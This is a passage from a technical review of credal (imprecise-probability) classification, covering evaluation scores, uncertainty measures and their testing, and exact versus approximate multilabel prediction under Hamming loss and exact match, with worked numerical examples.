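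A precise classifier can also return several classes to raise its score. If its probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the best single class has an expected u65 of 0.5, the best pair 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585, and all three 0.47. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) notes that finding the best set is fast. It only requires sorting the classes by probability and comparing the top one, the top two and so on. A good u65 score is therefore not evidence that the classifier needed a credal set.

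### Coverage and size

All these scores grade the final answer, which depends on the decision rule as well as the credal set. To grade the set itself, Löhr and colleagues pair coverage of the true distribution with efficiency, which is 1 minus the average width of the class intervals:

$$\text{efficiency} = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\overline{P}(k) - \underline{P}(k)\right]$$

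Here K is the number of classes, and the average runs over the test cases. A set that contains every distribution has full coverage and an efficiency of 0. A single distribution has an efficiency of 1 but almost no coverage, because it would have to match the truth exactly. One method is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Otherwise the user has to weigh coverage against efficiency. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025), which applies to both Bayesian and credal predictions, also leaves the trade-off between accuracy and precision to the user.

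Coverage and efficiency can both mislead. Coverage treats a set that misses the truth by 0.01 the same as one that misses it by 0.5. Efficiency averages interval widths across classes, so it looks better when there are many classes, since most of them are usually implausible. If two out of ten classes have intervals of width 0.5 and the other eight have width 0, the average is 0.1.

Coverage is also hard to check, because most data sets have one label per instance. Suppose a classifier predicts a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 that a photo shows a cat, and the label is "dog". The prediction may still be right, since it gave "dog" a probability between 0.3 and 0.4.

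Grouping similar predictions helps only a little. A tester could collect all the photos given a cat probability between 0.6 and 0.7 and check that 60 to 70 per cent of them show cats. But if half of the photos had a true probability of 0.35 and the other half 0.95, about 65 per cent would show cats, and the predictions would pass even though no interval contained the true probability. Checking each interval requires many labels for the same photo, as in CIFAR-10H.

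### No score makes an honest set the best report

For single distributions, one label per case is enough to compare forecasts. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of r has an expected penalty of

$$0.7\,(1-r)^2 + 0.3\,r^2$$

which is smallest at r = 0.7. Honesty is always the single best report, so the Brier score is strictly proper. No numerical score for credal sets has this property, as Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler stressed.

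Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that no strictly proper score exists for a forecaster whose belief is a set of distributions. Such a score would have to make her honest report at least as good as any other report under every distribution in the set, and better under at least one. If the score only has to make honesty at least as good as any other report, it must give every report the same value, which makes it useless.

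Suppose Ann is sure that the probability of rain is 0.3, and Bob thinks it could be anything from 0 to 1. Ann has only one distribution, so under a probability of 0.3 the report "0.3" must score better than "0 to 1". Bob's set also includes 0.3, so under that same probability "0 to 1" must score at least as well as "0.3", and no score can satisfy both conditions.

The proof assumes that a forecaster prefers one report to another only when its expected score is better under every distribution in her set. It also assumes the score doesn't depend on chance or on how anyone will use the forecast. If the forecaster instead used a decision rule such as gamma-maximin, she could compare any two reports, and the contradiction would disappear.

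Singh and colleagues build on this by including the decision-maker who will act on the forecast. She announces how she will combine the reported distributions, acts accordingly, and pays the forecaster a share of her gain. The forecaster uses the same rule to evaluate his own prospects. An honest report is then never worse for him than another report, but it may be no better. For example, if the decision-maker uses gamma-maximin with log-loss, she picks the reported distribution closest to uniform, as Löhr and colleagues show. She therefore acts on 0.5 whether the forecaster reports "0.2 to 0.7" or simply "0.5". Both reports earn him the same amount, so he has no reason to reveal the interval.

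The decision-maker can solve this problem by drawing a random weight w between 0 and 1 after she receives the report. She announces this plan in advance, then acts on w times the lower endpoint plus 1 − w times the upper one. If the forecaster believes "0.2 to 0.7", a weight of 0.4 makes his own combined probability 0.5, and a weight of 0.8 makes it 0.3. A report of "0.5" leads to the best action for the first weight but not for the second. Only reporting his true endpoints leads to the best action for every weight, provided that the best action is different for each probability.

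This works because the forecaster accepts the decision-maker's weights when judging his own prospects. A forecaster who thinks no weighting of his distributions is justified could reject hers, and would then be as undecided as before. The decision-maker must also let a random draw determine her action. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work. According to their survey, the philosopher Jason Konek has argued that the lack of such scores may be a feature of imprecise belief rather than a fault, and has developed scores that make the balance between optimism and pessimism explicit.

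### From a set to an amount of uncertainty

When researchers have neither many labels per case nor a strictly proper score, they usually reduce each credal set to a number that represents epistemic uncertainty, then test whether that number is useful. The most common choice is the entropy gap, which Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin use. It is the highest entropy in the set, which represents total uncertainty, minus the lowest, which represents the aleatoric part.

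González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, object that this difference is only what is left after a subtraction and has no clear meaning of its own. Löhr and colleagues, who use the difference, describe the decomposition behind it as axiomatically justified. Finding the highest entropy also requires an iterative search for every prediction.

González-García and colleagues propose measuring distances instead, mainly the total variation distance introduced earlier. For each class, they find the largest distance between any distribution in the set and complete certainty about that class. Total uncertainty is the smallest of these distances across the classes. Aleatoric uncertainty is a range, because each distribution in the set has its own distance from certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is half the largest distance between any two distributions in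 the set.

With two classes, suppose the probability of one of them runs from a to b. The measures are then

$$\text{total} = \min(1-a,\, b), \qquad \text{lowest aleatoric} = \min(a,\, 1-b), \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{b-a}{2}$$

For the interval from 0.2 to 0.7, total uncertainty is 0.7, which is also the worst-case error rate of the gamma-maximin answer under zero-one loss. Other intervals show how the two approaches differ:

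| Interval | Entropy difference (bits) | Total, by distance | Aleatoric, by distance | Epistemic, by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.02 |

The first three intervals are equally wide, but their entropy differences range from 0.19 to 1 because entropy changes slowly near one half and quickly near 0 and 1. The interval from 0 to 0.5 gets the same value as complete ignorance, and the narrow interval from 0.01 to 0.05 gets a higher value than the one from 0.25 to 0.75. The entropy difference may suit someone who uses log-loss, under which the difference between 1 and 5 per cent can matter a lot, but it is hard to defend as a measure of how little the classifier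 knows.

The distance-based measure has limits too. It depends on the set's most extreme members, so one badly trained network in an ensemble can change it greatly. It also doesn't depend on the decision threshold. The intervals from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 0.35 to 0.65 have the same epistemic uncertainty, but when both kinds of error have equal losses, a skeptical classifier abstains only on the second.

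An older alternative, the generalised Hartley measure, uses lower probabilities to measure how many classes remain possible. With two classes it equals the interval's width, so it avoids the problem near 0 and 1. But it sums over every group of classes, and twenty classes form more than a million groups.

### Accuracy after rejection

No data set records the correct amount of uncertainty for each case, so researchers test these numbers on other tasks. A common one is the rejection test that Wang and Chau used, which averages accuracy over all rejection rates. González-García and colleagues ran this test on 59 data sets with at most ten classes. When they ranked cases by epistemic uncertainty, accuracy averaged 86.8 per cent with the distance-based measure, 87.1 with the Hartley measure and 79.5 with the entropy difference. The distance-based measure took an average of 0.004 seconds per test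 set, and the other two took about nine seconds each.

Ranking by aleatoric uncertainty did better than all of these, at 89.2 per cent with either distance or entropy. We can't expect an epistemic measure to score best on this test. Suppose one case is a fair coin toss, for which the classifier gives the correct probabilities but is still wrong half the time. In another case, it is wrong 40 per cent of the time, but a perfect classifier would be wrong only 10 per cent. Rejecting the coin toss first improves accuracy more, although better knowledge would help only with the other case.

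Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, call the avoidable part of the loss regret. It is the expected loss of the classifier's answer minus that of the best possible answer, which is 0 for the coin toss and 0.3 for the other case. They prove that the best way to limit both loss and regret is to reject cases according to

$$(1-\lambda)\,A + \lambda\,E$$

where A is the unavoidable loss, E is the regret, and λ lies between ½ and 1. With λ = ½ the two count equally, which is the right ranking for accuracy after rejection. With λ = 1 only regret counts. Someone who wants to test epistemic uncertainty should therefore measure the regret that remains after rejection, which again requires many labels for each case.

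### Unfamiliar images

The other common test is out-of-distribution detection, which the earlier experiments with house numbers used to compare neural methods. *probly* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing uncertainty methods, gives the usual reason for this test, which is that an input from a distribution the classifier has never seen is the prototypical case of ignorance.

Paplhám and colleagues argue that the test measures something else. By a standard result in statistics, the best possible detector ranks each input x by the ratio

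$$\frac{p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}$$

This ratio depends only on how common such an input is in each collection, not on the labels, the loss or the classifier's errors. Suppose a kind of photo is ten times as common in the unfamiliar collection as in the familiar one, and the classifier gives it exactly the right class probabilities. A good detector flags the photo even though the classifier's regret on it is zero. More training data would reduce the classifier's epistemic uncertainty without changing the ratio. And if the tester replaces house numbers with pictures of clothing in the unfamiliar collection, the ideal ranking changes even though the classifier hasn't changed.

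Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful for a system that must refuse them. If a classifier's ten labels are all animals and vehicles, a photo of a house number has no correct label, so regret isn't well defined for it. The objection is to using this ability as evidence about epistemic uncertainty in general, as papers on credal prediction still do. Hofman and colleagues, for example, describe strong performance on the detection test as a sign that a method represents epistemic uncertainty well, although the relative-likelihood ensemble with the best coverage did worst on it.

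To see whether the distinction matters in practice, Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by each test on images that many people had labelled. On CIFAR-10H under log-loss, the regret ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking by how well methods detected similar but unfamiliar images, and 0.04 when the unfamiliar images were very different. Regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation of 0.93, so chance variation in training doesn't explain the disagreement. The two tests agreed more under other losses, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.53, and on photos of faces labelled by apparent age, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47. None of the families of methods they list is credal, so how credal predictors would rank is unknown. Their regret also includes errors from an unsuitable model or poor training, which more data might not correct.

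Accuracy after rejection agreed much better with regret, with a correlation of 0.96 between the rankings on CIFAR-10H. Regret made up about 69 per cent of the loss there, so the two tests put the images in nearly the same order. The agreement can disappear when most of the loss is unavoidable. On one set of tree photos, regret made up only 23 per cent of the loss for networks that learned from the annotators' full distributions, and the correlation fell to 0.25.

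*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the best measure depends on the task. For rejection, the measure should use the same loss as the task, while a measure based on log-loss was the most reliable at detecting unfamiliar images. Paplhám and colleagues also tested whether separate estimates of A and E help limit both loss and regret. On the two data sets where loss and regret clearly differed, the best combination of a method's two estimates typically came only 4 and 9 per cent closer to the ideal trade-off than the better estimate alone.

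## Several labels at once under Hamming loss

A classifier that predicts ten labels has 1,024 possible answers, and comparing each with every other under maximality takes 1,047,552 tests. With a single distribution and Hamming loss, it is enough to compare each label's probability with one half instead. Destercke (2014), in *Multilabel Prediction with Probability Sets*, showed that a similar shortcut works for a credal set, but the answer is approximate.

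### Two numbers per label

Destercke's shortcut uses only the lower and upper probability of each label. Write Yᵢ for the true value of label i. The prediction for that label is

$$\hat{y}_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \underline{P}(Y_i = 1) > \tfrac12 \\ 0 & \text{if } \overline{P}(Y_i = 1) < \tfrac12 \\ * & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If three labels have the intervals 0.6 to 0.8, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.4, the answer is (1, \*, 0). Ten labels require twenty numbers, two endpoints for each interval.

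The shortcut never discards a maximal vector. If a vector has a 0 for the first of these labels, changing it to a 1 reduces that label's expected loss from at least 0.6 to at most 0.4 and leaves the expected loss from the other labels unchanged. The changed vector is therefore better under every distribution in the set, so the original is not maximal. The same argument works for any label whose interval lies entirely on one side of one half.

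But the shortcut can keep vectors that maximality discards. In *Cost-sensitive classification and imprecise probabilities*, Destercke calls the shortcut an outer approximation that is easy to read and compute.

### What the intervals leave out

Suppose a credal set contains two distributions and all their mixtures. The first gives two labels the probabilities 0.45 and 0.70, and the second gives them 0.70 and 0.45. Both intervals run from 0.45 to 0.70, so the shortcut returns (\*, \*), which stands for all four vectors. Here are the expected Hamming losses:

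| Answer | First distribution | Second distribution | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 01 | **0.75** | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.25 | **0.75** | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.85 | 0.85 | **0.85** |

The two label probabilities sum to 1.15 under both distributions, and therefore under every mixture of them. The expected loss is thus always 1.15 for 00 and 0.85 for 11, so 11 always beats 00. Each of the other three vectors is best under some distribution. The exact answer is therefore the set {01, 10, 11}, which no partial vector can express, since (\*, \*) also includes 00.

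In this set, one label's probability is high whenever the other's is low, but the separate intervals leave out this relationship. The pairs of probabilities form a line segment from (0.45, 0.70) to (0.70, 0.45), while the two intervals allow every point in the square around it. That square includes (0.45, 0.45), where 00 would be the best answer. The boxes and hulls built from neural networks differ in the same way.

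Suppose the labels are diabetes and hypertension. From the exact answer, a doctor can conclude that "neither" is a poor prediction to record, but not that the patient has at least one of the two conditions. The first distribution gives hypertension a probability of 0.70, so the probability that the patient has neither could still be as high as 0.30.

Although the shortcut is approximate, it never stars a label needlessly. If a label's interval contains one half, some distribution in the set makes 1 an optimal value for that label and some distribution makes 0 optimal. The exact answer must therefore contain a vector with a 1 there and another with a 0, so any partial vector that covers the exact answer has to star the label too. A user who sees only a partial vector loses nothing by the shortcut, and the exact method is worth the extra computation only when someone can use the specific combinations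 of labels in the exact answer.

### The exact test

In *Distributionally Robust, Skeptical Binary Inferences in Multi-label Problems*, Carranza Alarcón and Destercke (2021) found the exact answer under maximality without comparing every pair of vectors. They extended the work in 2022. Their method is based on a short calculation.

Take two vectors y and y′. The labels on which they agree add the same amount to both losses and cancel out. Let I be the set of k labels on which they differ, and let aᵢ be the value that y gives to label i. Since each label has only two values, y′ gives the opposite one. On label i, y′ is wrong with probability P(Yᵢ = aᵢ), and y is wrong with probability 1 − P(Yᵢ = aᵢ). The expected loss of y′ minus that of y is therefore

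$$\sum_{i \in I} \Big[ P(Y_i = a_i) - \big(1 - P(Y_i = a_i)\big) \Big] \;=\; 2\sum_{i \in I} P(Y_i = a_i) - k$$

Maximality discards y′ if this difference is positive under every distribution in the credal set, which is the same as

$$\inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \sum_{i \in I} P(Y_i = a_i) \;>\; \frac{k}{2}$$

An assignment of values to k labels thus beats the opposite assignment if the lowest sum of its label probabilities over the credal set exceeds k/2. In the two-label example, 11 has a lowest sum of 1.15, which exceeds 1, so it beats 00, and 00 is ruled out. Under the first distribution, 10 has a sum of 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75, so it doesn't beat 01, although it would under the second.

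With k = 1, the test is whether the lowest probability of a single value exceeds one half. The shortcut runs exactly these tests, so it is the first stage of the exact method.

The later stages are unnecessary with a single distribution. If k probabilities sum to more than k/2, at least one of them exceeds one half, and the test on that label alone rules out the losing vector. With a credal set, the label whose probability exceeds one half can change from one distribution to the next. In the example, it is the second label under the first distribution and the first label under the second, so neither label passes the test alone, although the two pass together.

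### Counting the checks

The algorithm starts with all 2^m vectors. For each group of labels and each assignment of values to them, it finds the lowest sum, over the credal set, of the probabilities that the labels take their assigned values. If this sum exceeds half the number of labels in the group, the algorithm deletes every vector that has the opposite values on those labels, whatever its values on the others. The vectors that remain at the end are the maximal ones. These checks cover every pair of different vectors, because the labels on which two vectors differ form one of the groups.

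With five labels, for example, one check can show that 000 beats 111 on the first three. This settles four comparisons, one for each combination of values of the last two labels, because those labels don't affect the result.

Each label can enter a check with the value 1, enter with the value 0, or stay out. That gives 3^m possibilities, of which one leaves out every label and tests nothing, so the algorithm makes 3^m − 1 checks. Plain enumeration makes 2^m(2^m − 1) comparisons:

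| Labels | Vectors | Comparisons by enumeration | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,047,552 | 59,048 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion | about 3.5 billion |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 1.2 quintillion | about 206 trillion |

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke call this almost linear in the number of vectors, which understates the growth. For n vectors, 3^m equals n to the power log₂ 3, or about n^1.585. The algorithm makes about 58 checks per vector with ten labels and about 3,300 with twenty. At a million checks a second, ten labels would take about 0.06 seconds, twenty labels about an hour, and thirty labels about six and a half years.

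Some of these checks are unnecessary. Every discarded option loses to at least one maximal option, so Nakharutai and colleagues stop comparing options with ones already eliminated. Under Hamming loss, the same fact avoids even more checks. All the maximal vectors agree on the labels that the shortcut has decided, so if a vector that survives the shortcut loses at all, it loses to one that differs from it only on starred labels. The algorithm therefore only has to check groups of starred labels. If the shortcut decides twelve of twenty labels and stars eight, the algorithm needs 3^8 − 1 = 6,560 checks instead of 3.5 billion.

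Picking any one distribution from the set halves the number again, because an assignment and its opposite can't both have a sum above k/2 under that distribution. Picking one distribution also halves the number for maximality in general.

### A tree with two labels

How hard it is to find the lowest sum depends on the form of the credal set. If a few distributions generate the set, a program can add up the label probabilities under each and take the smallest total. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke mostly use probability trees, which predict the labels one after another. Each branching point has an interval for the probability that the next label applies, given the values of the earlier ones.

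In a poster about the method, Carranza-Alarcón and Destercke (2021) work through a small tree. The first label applies with probability between 0.456 and 0.556. The second applies with probability between 0.613 and 0.713 if the first does, and between 0.138 and 0.238 if it doesn't.

To test the assignment 10, a program works backwards from the end of the tree and counts how many labels match the assignment. If the first label is 1, it matches, and the second label is 0 with a probability of at least 0.287, which makes at least 1.287 expected matches. If the first label is 0, only the second can match, with a probability of at least 0.762. The lowest total puts as little weight as possible on the larger number:

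$$0.456 \times 1.287 + 0.544 \times 0.762 \approx 1.001$$

This is just above 1, so 10 beats 01. The tree needs eight checks in all:

| Assignment | Lowest sum | Must exceed | Would delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| first label 1 | 0.456 | 0.5 | 00, 01 |
| first label 0 | 0.444 | 0.5 | 10, 11 |
| second label 1 | 0.354 | 0.5 | 00, 10 |
| second label 0 | 0.498 | 0.5 | 01, 11 |
| 11 | 0.810 | 1 | 00 |
| 00 | 0.942 | 1 | 11 |
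| 01 | 0.846 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | **1.001** | 1 | 01 |

The four single-label checks all fail, so the shortcut returns (\*, \*). The exact answer is 00, 10 and 11.

Adding the separate minimums for "first label 1" and "second label 0" gives 0.456 + 0.498 = 0.954, which would not have been enough. These minimums occur under different distributions. The second label is least likely to be 0 when the first is most likely to be 1, and the first label's probability of being 1 is then 0.556 instead of 0.456.

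The result is also fragile, since the check passes by about a thousandth. If the lower bound on the first label's probability were 0.45 instead of 0.456, the sum would fall to 0.998 and 01 would stay. Slightly wider intervals would change the exact method's answer but not the shortcut's.

### When each label has its own model

The cautious version of binary relevance gives each label its own interval, for instance from one naive credal classifier per label, and still treats the labels as independent. Each distribution in the credal set takes one probability from every label's interval and multiplies them as for independent events. If it takes 0.6 for the first of two labels and 0.3 for the second, for example, it gives the vector 10 a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The set contains one such distribution for every possible choice of values. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke prove that the shortcut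 is exact for such a set.

The reason is that nothing links one label's probability to another's. A single distribution can push all of them to their worst values at once, so the lowest sum is the sum of the separate lowest values:

$$\inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{i \in I} P(Y_i = a_i) = \sum_{i \in I} \underline{P}(Y_i = a_i)$$

If this sum exceeds k/2, at least one of its k terms exceeds one half, and the check on the corresponding label alone deletes the same vectors. Checks on larger groups therefore never delete anything new, so the shortcut gives the exact answer, a partial vector, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of labels.

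Maximality and E-admissibility also agree here. Any vector that fits the partial vector is optimal under some distribution in the set, which can be built by choosing a probability for each label from its interval. For a starred label, the interval contains one half, and at that value 1 and 0 are equally good. For a decided label, any value in the interval works. Every maximal vector is therefore E-admissible, and Troffaes had already proved the converse for all credal sets. So the gamma-maximin answer is also E-admissible, which is not true in general.

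Without binary relevance, maximality and E-admissibility can disagree even with two labels. Suppose the set contains the distributions with label probabilities (0.60, 0.38) and (0.20, 0.90), and all their mixtures. The probabilities sum to only 0.98 under the first distribution, so 11 doesn't beat 00 there. Neither 10 nor 01 beats 00 under every distribution in the set, so maximality keeps 00. But 00 is optimal only if both probabilities are at most one half. The first probability is that low only when the second distribution has a weight of at least 0.25, and the second probability is then at least 0.51. No mixture makes 00 optimal, so E-admissibility drops it. With independent intervals, the set would include the pair (0.20, 0.38), under which 00 is optimal, and both rules would keep it.

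The earlier example changes in the same way if the two labels have independent intervals from 0.45 to 0.70. Both probabilities can then be 0.45 at once, so the lowest sum for 11 is 0.90 instead of 1.15. The check fails, 00 stays, and the shortcut's answer, (\*, \*), is now exact.

The shortcut is exact for this enlarged credal set but still too cautious for the original one. An ensemble might contain two networks that both treat the labels as independent and predict (0.45, 0.70) and (0.70, 0.45). Keeping only the interval [0.45, 0.70] for each label adds distributions that neither network predicted and that no mixture of the two would produce.

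Expected Hamming loss depends only on the probability of each label, so the proof doesn't require the labels to be independent. It requires only that the label probabilities can take every combination of their lower and upper bounds. A set that contains all distributions with label probabilities in the given intervals meets this condition too, however strongly the labels depend on one another.

### How often the shortcut is exact

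For trees, Carranza Alarcón and Destercke measured the difference by simulation. They generated random probability trees, widened their probabilities into intervals by a small, medium or large amount, and counted how often the shortcut and the exact method gave the same answer. The slides by Carranza-Alarcon and Destercke (2021) give results for two to eleven labels, of which these are four:

| Labels | Small imprecision | Medium | Large |
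|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 99.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 90.9% | 97.9% | 100% |
| 8 | 78.6% | 97.7% | 100% |
| 11 | 73.6% | 97.2% | 100% |

At the smallest level of imprecision, agreement falls steadily as labels are added. More labels form more groups, and each group adds a check that may succeed when all the single-label checks have failed.

The perfect agreement at the largest level of imprecision is weak evidence for the shortcut, because when the intervals are very wide, hardly any check of any size can succeed and both methods keep nearly every vector. With no imprecision, both return the same single vector unless there is a tie. The shortcut does worst at the levels in between, which are also where a cautious classifier is most useful. There the set is narrow enough to rule out some vectors but wide enough to leave several labels undecided.

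The percentages count a case as a failure if the shortcut keeps even one vector too many, so they don't show how much larger its answers were. One extra vector out of 1,024 would hardly matter. The trees were also random, and trees learned from data may link the labels more or less strongly. The simulation shows that the gap is common with many labels, but a designer would have to measure it again on their own model.

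### What remains exponential

Outside binary relevance and similar cases, the number of checks still triples with each additional starred label. Each check can also require a lot of computation. A full tree for m labels has 2^m − 1 branching points, or about a million for twenty labels, and a credal set defined by constraints on whole vectors has 2^m unknown probabilities. Destercke thought plain enumeration was workable only below about fifteen labels, and only if each comparison was quick to compute. The exact method can handle more labels than plain enumeration, but the number is still limited.

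The answer can also contain up to 2^m vectors, and any algorithm needs at least one step per vector to list them. A long list is also not much use to a person. It may be better to report the partial vector together with the larger checks that succeeded, since each of these checks amounts to a short rule. In the two-label example, the report would be "(\*, \*), but not 00".

E-admissibility can take much less computation than maximality when a few distributions generate the set, although Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen describe it as the harder rule in general. With two distributions, each label's probability changes linearly as the weight shifts from one to the other, so it crosses one half at most once. Unless two labels cross at the same point or a label stays at exactly one half, ten labels give at most eleven E-admissible vectors, and a program can find them by sorting the crossing points.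 In the first example, the optimal vector changes from 01 to 11 when the second distribution's weight reaches 0.2, and from 11 to 10 when it reaches 0.8. All of these vectors are also maximal, so the exact method can start with them already found.

Later work added more easy cases. In *Optimization Problems with Evidential Linear Objective*, Vu, Afifi and colleagues study decisions whose loss is a weighted sum with uncertain weights. Hamming loss has this form, because changing a prediction from 0 to 1 on label i changes the loss by 1 − 2Yᵢ. They represent the uncertainty by a belief function, which assigns probability to sets of possible outcomes instead of single outcomes. They then characterise the best solutions under maximality, E-admissibility and three other rules when each weight can vary separately within those sets. According to LGI2A, a computer science laboratory at the Université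 d'Artois, a thesis defended there in December 2024 found that maximality and E-admissibility are equivalent in many situations.

Missing labels give a simple example of such a belief function. Suppose the five past patients most similar to a new one have the records 11, 11, 00, 1\* and \*0, where a star is a blank. Depending on how the blanks are filled, the first label has a probability from 3/5 to 4/5 and the second from 2/5 to 3/5. Each blank can be filled separately, so every corner of the box is possible, including the one where both probabilities are lowest. The shortcut's answer, (1, \*), is therefore exact, although the two labels are far from independent in these records.

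Conformal prediction sets can also contain a huge number of label vectors. *Scaling Multi-Label Conformal Prediction with Label Interactions* (2025) starts from the observation that testing every vector takes too much computation. Ledaguenel, Capelli and Lagniez (2026), in *Efficient Confidence Set Enumeration for Multi-label Conformal Classification*, give an algorithm that lists the accepted vectors one at a time, with a delay between vectors that grows only linearly. It works for scores that are sums over the labels, and they extend it to problems where a logical circuit specifies which combinations of labels are valid. These methods don't transfer directly to finding maximal vectors, because they accept or reject each vector on its own score, whereas a vector is maximal only if no other vector beats it.

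## Exact match, chains of labels and rankings

Exact match, or zero-one loss on whole label vectors, gives no credit for a partly correct answer. Under this loss, one vector beats another if it is more probable under every distribution in the credal set.

Suppose the first of two labels applies with a probability q between 0.45 and 0.70. The second applies with probability 0.1 if the first does, and 0.6 if it doesn't.

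| Vector | Probability | With q = 0.45 | With q = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9q | **0.405** | **0.630** |
| 01 | 0.6(1 − q) | 0.330 | 0.180 |
| 00 | 0.4(1 − q) | 0.220 | 0.120 |
| 11 | 0.1q | 0.045 | 0.070 |

Vector 10 is the most probable for every q in the range, so it is the only answer under exact match. Under Hamming loss the answer is (\*, 0). The first label is undecided because its probability is below one half for some q and above it for others, and the second is 0 because its overall probability runs from 0.25 to 0.375. Exact match gives a definite first label because the vectors without that label, 00 and 01, split their probability, and neither is ever as probable as 10.

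This difference disappears under binary relevance, where the labels are independent and each has its own interval. If two vectors differ on the labels in I, and the first gives label i the value aᵢ, then the lowest ratio of their probabilities is

$$\prod_{i \in I} \frac{\underline{P}(Y_i = a_i)}{1 - \underline{P}(Y_i = a_i)}$$

A product can exceed 1 only if one of its factors does, which means the corresponding label's lower probability exceeds one half. That label alone then rules out the losing vector, so comparing each interval with one half gives the exact answer for both losses.

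### A tree over the labels

For dependent labels, a classifier needs a joint model that it can search quickly. In *An Ensemble of Bayesian Networks for Multilabel Classification*, Antonucci, Corani and colleagues (2013) pooled the joint distributions of several Bayesian networks (graphs of the direct dependencies between variables) and searched for the most probable label vector. This search was slow. In *Trading off Speed and Accuracy in Multilabel Classification*, Corani, Antonucci and colleagues (2014) replaced the ensemble with a single network. The time saved grows exponentially with the difference between the number of labels and the network's treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree (a tree has treewidth 1).

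Both models were precise. Antonucci and Corani (2015) presented a credal version in *The Multilabel Naive Credal Classifier*, and a journal article under the same title followed in 2017. Their graph is a tree. One label, the super-class, is the parent of all the others, and every label has its own copy of every feature. With labels c₁ to cₙ and features f₁ to fₖ, the joint probability is

$$P(c, f) = P(c_1) \prod_{l=2}^{n} P(c_l \mid c_1) \prod_{l=1}^{n} \prod_{j=1}^{k} P(f_j \mid c_l)$$

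The method uses the data to choose one label as the super-class, and the other labels depend on one another only through it. It then uses Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model to turn the counts behind the probabilities into a credal set, as the naive credal classifier does for a single label.

Copying the features keeps the graph a tree, but the model then counts one observation several times. A word in an article can count as evidence about the super-class directly, and again through each of the other labels. This can make the probabilities too extreme, as already happens in naive Bayes when features are correlated.

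### Two questions per label

The number of non-dominated vectors can grow exponentially with the number of labels, so Antonucci and Corani don't list them. For each label l and each value v, they ask only whether at least one non-dominated vector gives that label that value. The answer is yes if

$$\min_{c'' :\, c''_l = v}\ \max_{c'}\ \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \frac{P(c', f)}{P(c'', f)} \;\le\; 1$$

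The infimum is the lowest ratio of a rival's probability to the candidate's over the credal set. If it exceeds 1, the rival beats the candidate under every distribution. The maximum selects the rival with the highest infimum, and the minimum over candidates tests whether any candidate avoids being beaten under every distribution even by that rival.

In the two-label example, the candidates without the first label are 00 and 01. The strongest rival to both is 10, with a lowest ratio of 0.405/0.220 ≈ 1.84 against 00 and 0.405/0.330 ≈ 1.23 against 01. Both ratios exceed 1, so every surviving vector includes the first label.

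With 22 labels, there are about 4.2 million vectors and 17.6 trillion ordered pairs to compare, but only 44 of these tests to run. Each test is an optimisation problem. According to Antonucci and Corani, its complexity is exponential in the network's treewidth if each probability table has its own credal set. Their classifier instead links the tables through shared imaginary cases, which they say makes the problem harder to compute.

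The user gets two rows of ones and zeros. This is the example from their slides:

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some surviving vector has the label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Some surviving vector lacks the label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Labels 1 and 3 apply in both surviving vectors, label 4 applies in neither, and label 2 applies in only one. The smallest partial vector that contains both is (1, \*, 1, 0), and it contains no others. In other cases, the smallest partial vector can also include vectors that the classifier has ruled out.

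Antonucci and Corani ran what they called preliminary tests on four data sets:

| Data set | Labels | Features used, out of those available | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 6 | 44 of 72 | 593 |
| Scene | 6 | 224 of 294 | 2,407 |
| E-mobility | 10 | 14 of 18 | 4,226 |
| Slashdot | 22 | 496 of 1,079 | 3,782 |

The charts show, for each label, how often all the surviving vectors agreed, and how accurate the precise version of the classifier was when they agreed and when they didn't. This is a sensible test of whether the credal version abstains on difficult cases, but there is no overall figure for how much it helps.

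Carranza Alarcón and Destercke object that multi-label work seldom uses zero-one loss. With 22 labels, this loss penalizes one wrong label as heavily as 22, which rarely reflects what a user cares about. Antonucci and Corani listed other losses, continuous features and richer graphs as future work.

### When an early label is undecided

A classifier chain is a way to use dependence between labels that takes less computation. It predicts the labels one at a time and feeds each prediction into the next step as an extra feature. Jesse Read and colleagues introduced the method in 2009. It approximates the best prediction under exact match and needs only one binary decision per label, but later steps use earlier predictions as if they were correct.

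If a precise model estimates q at 0.45 in the two-label example, the chain predicts 0 for the first label. Given that 0, the second label is 1 with probability 0.6, so the chain returns 01, although 10 is more probable. With an estimate of 0.55 it returns 10, so a small change in one estimate reverses both labels.

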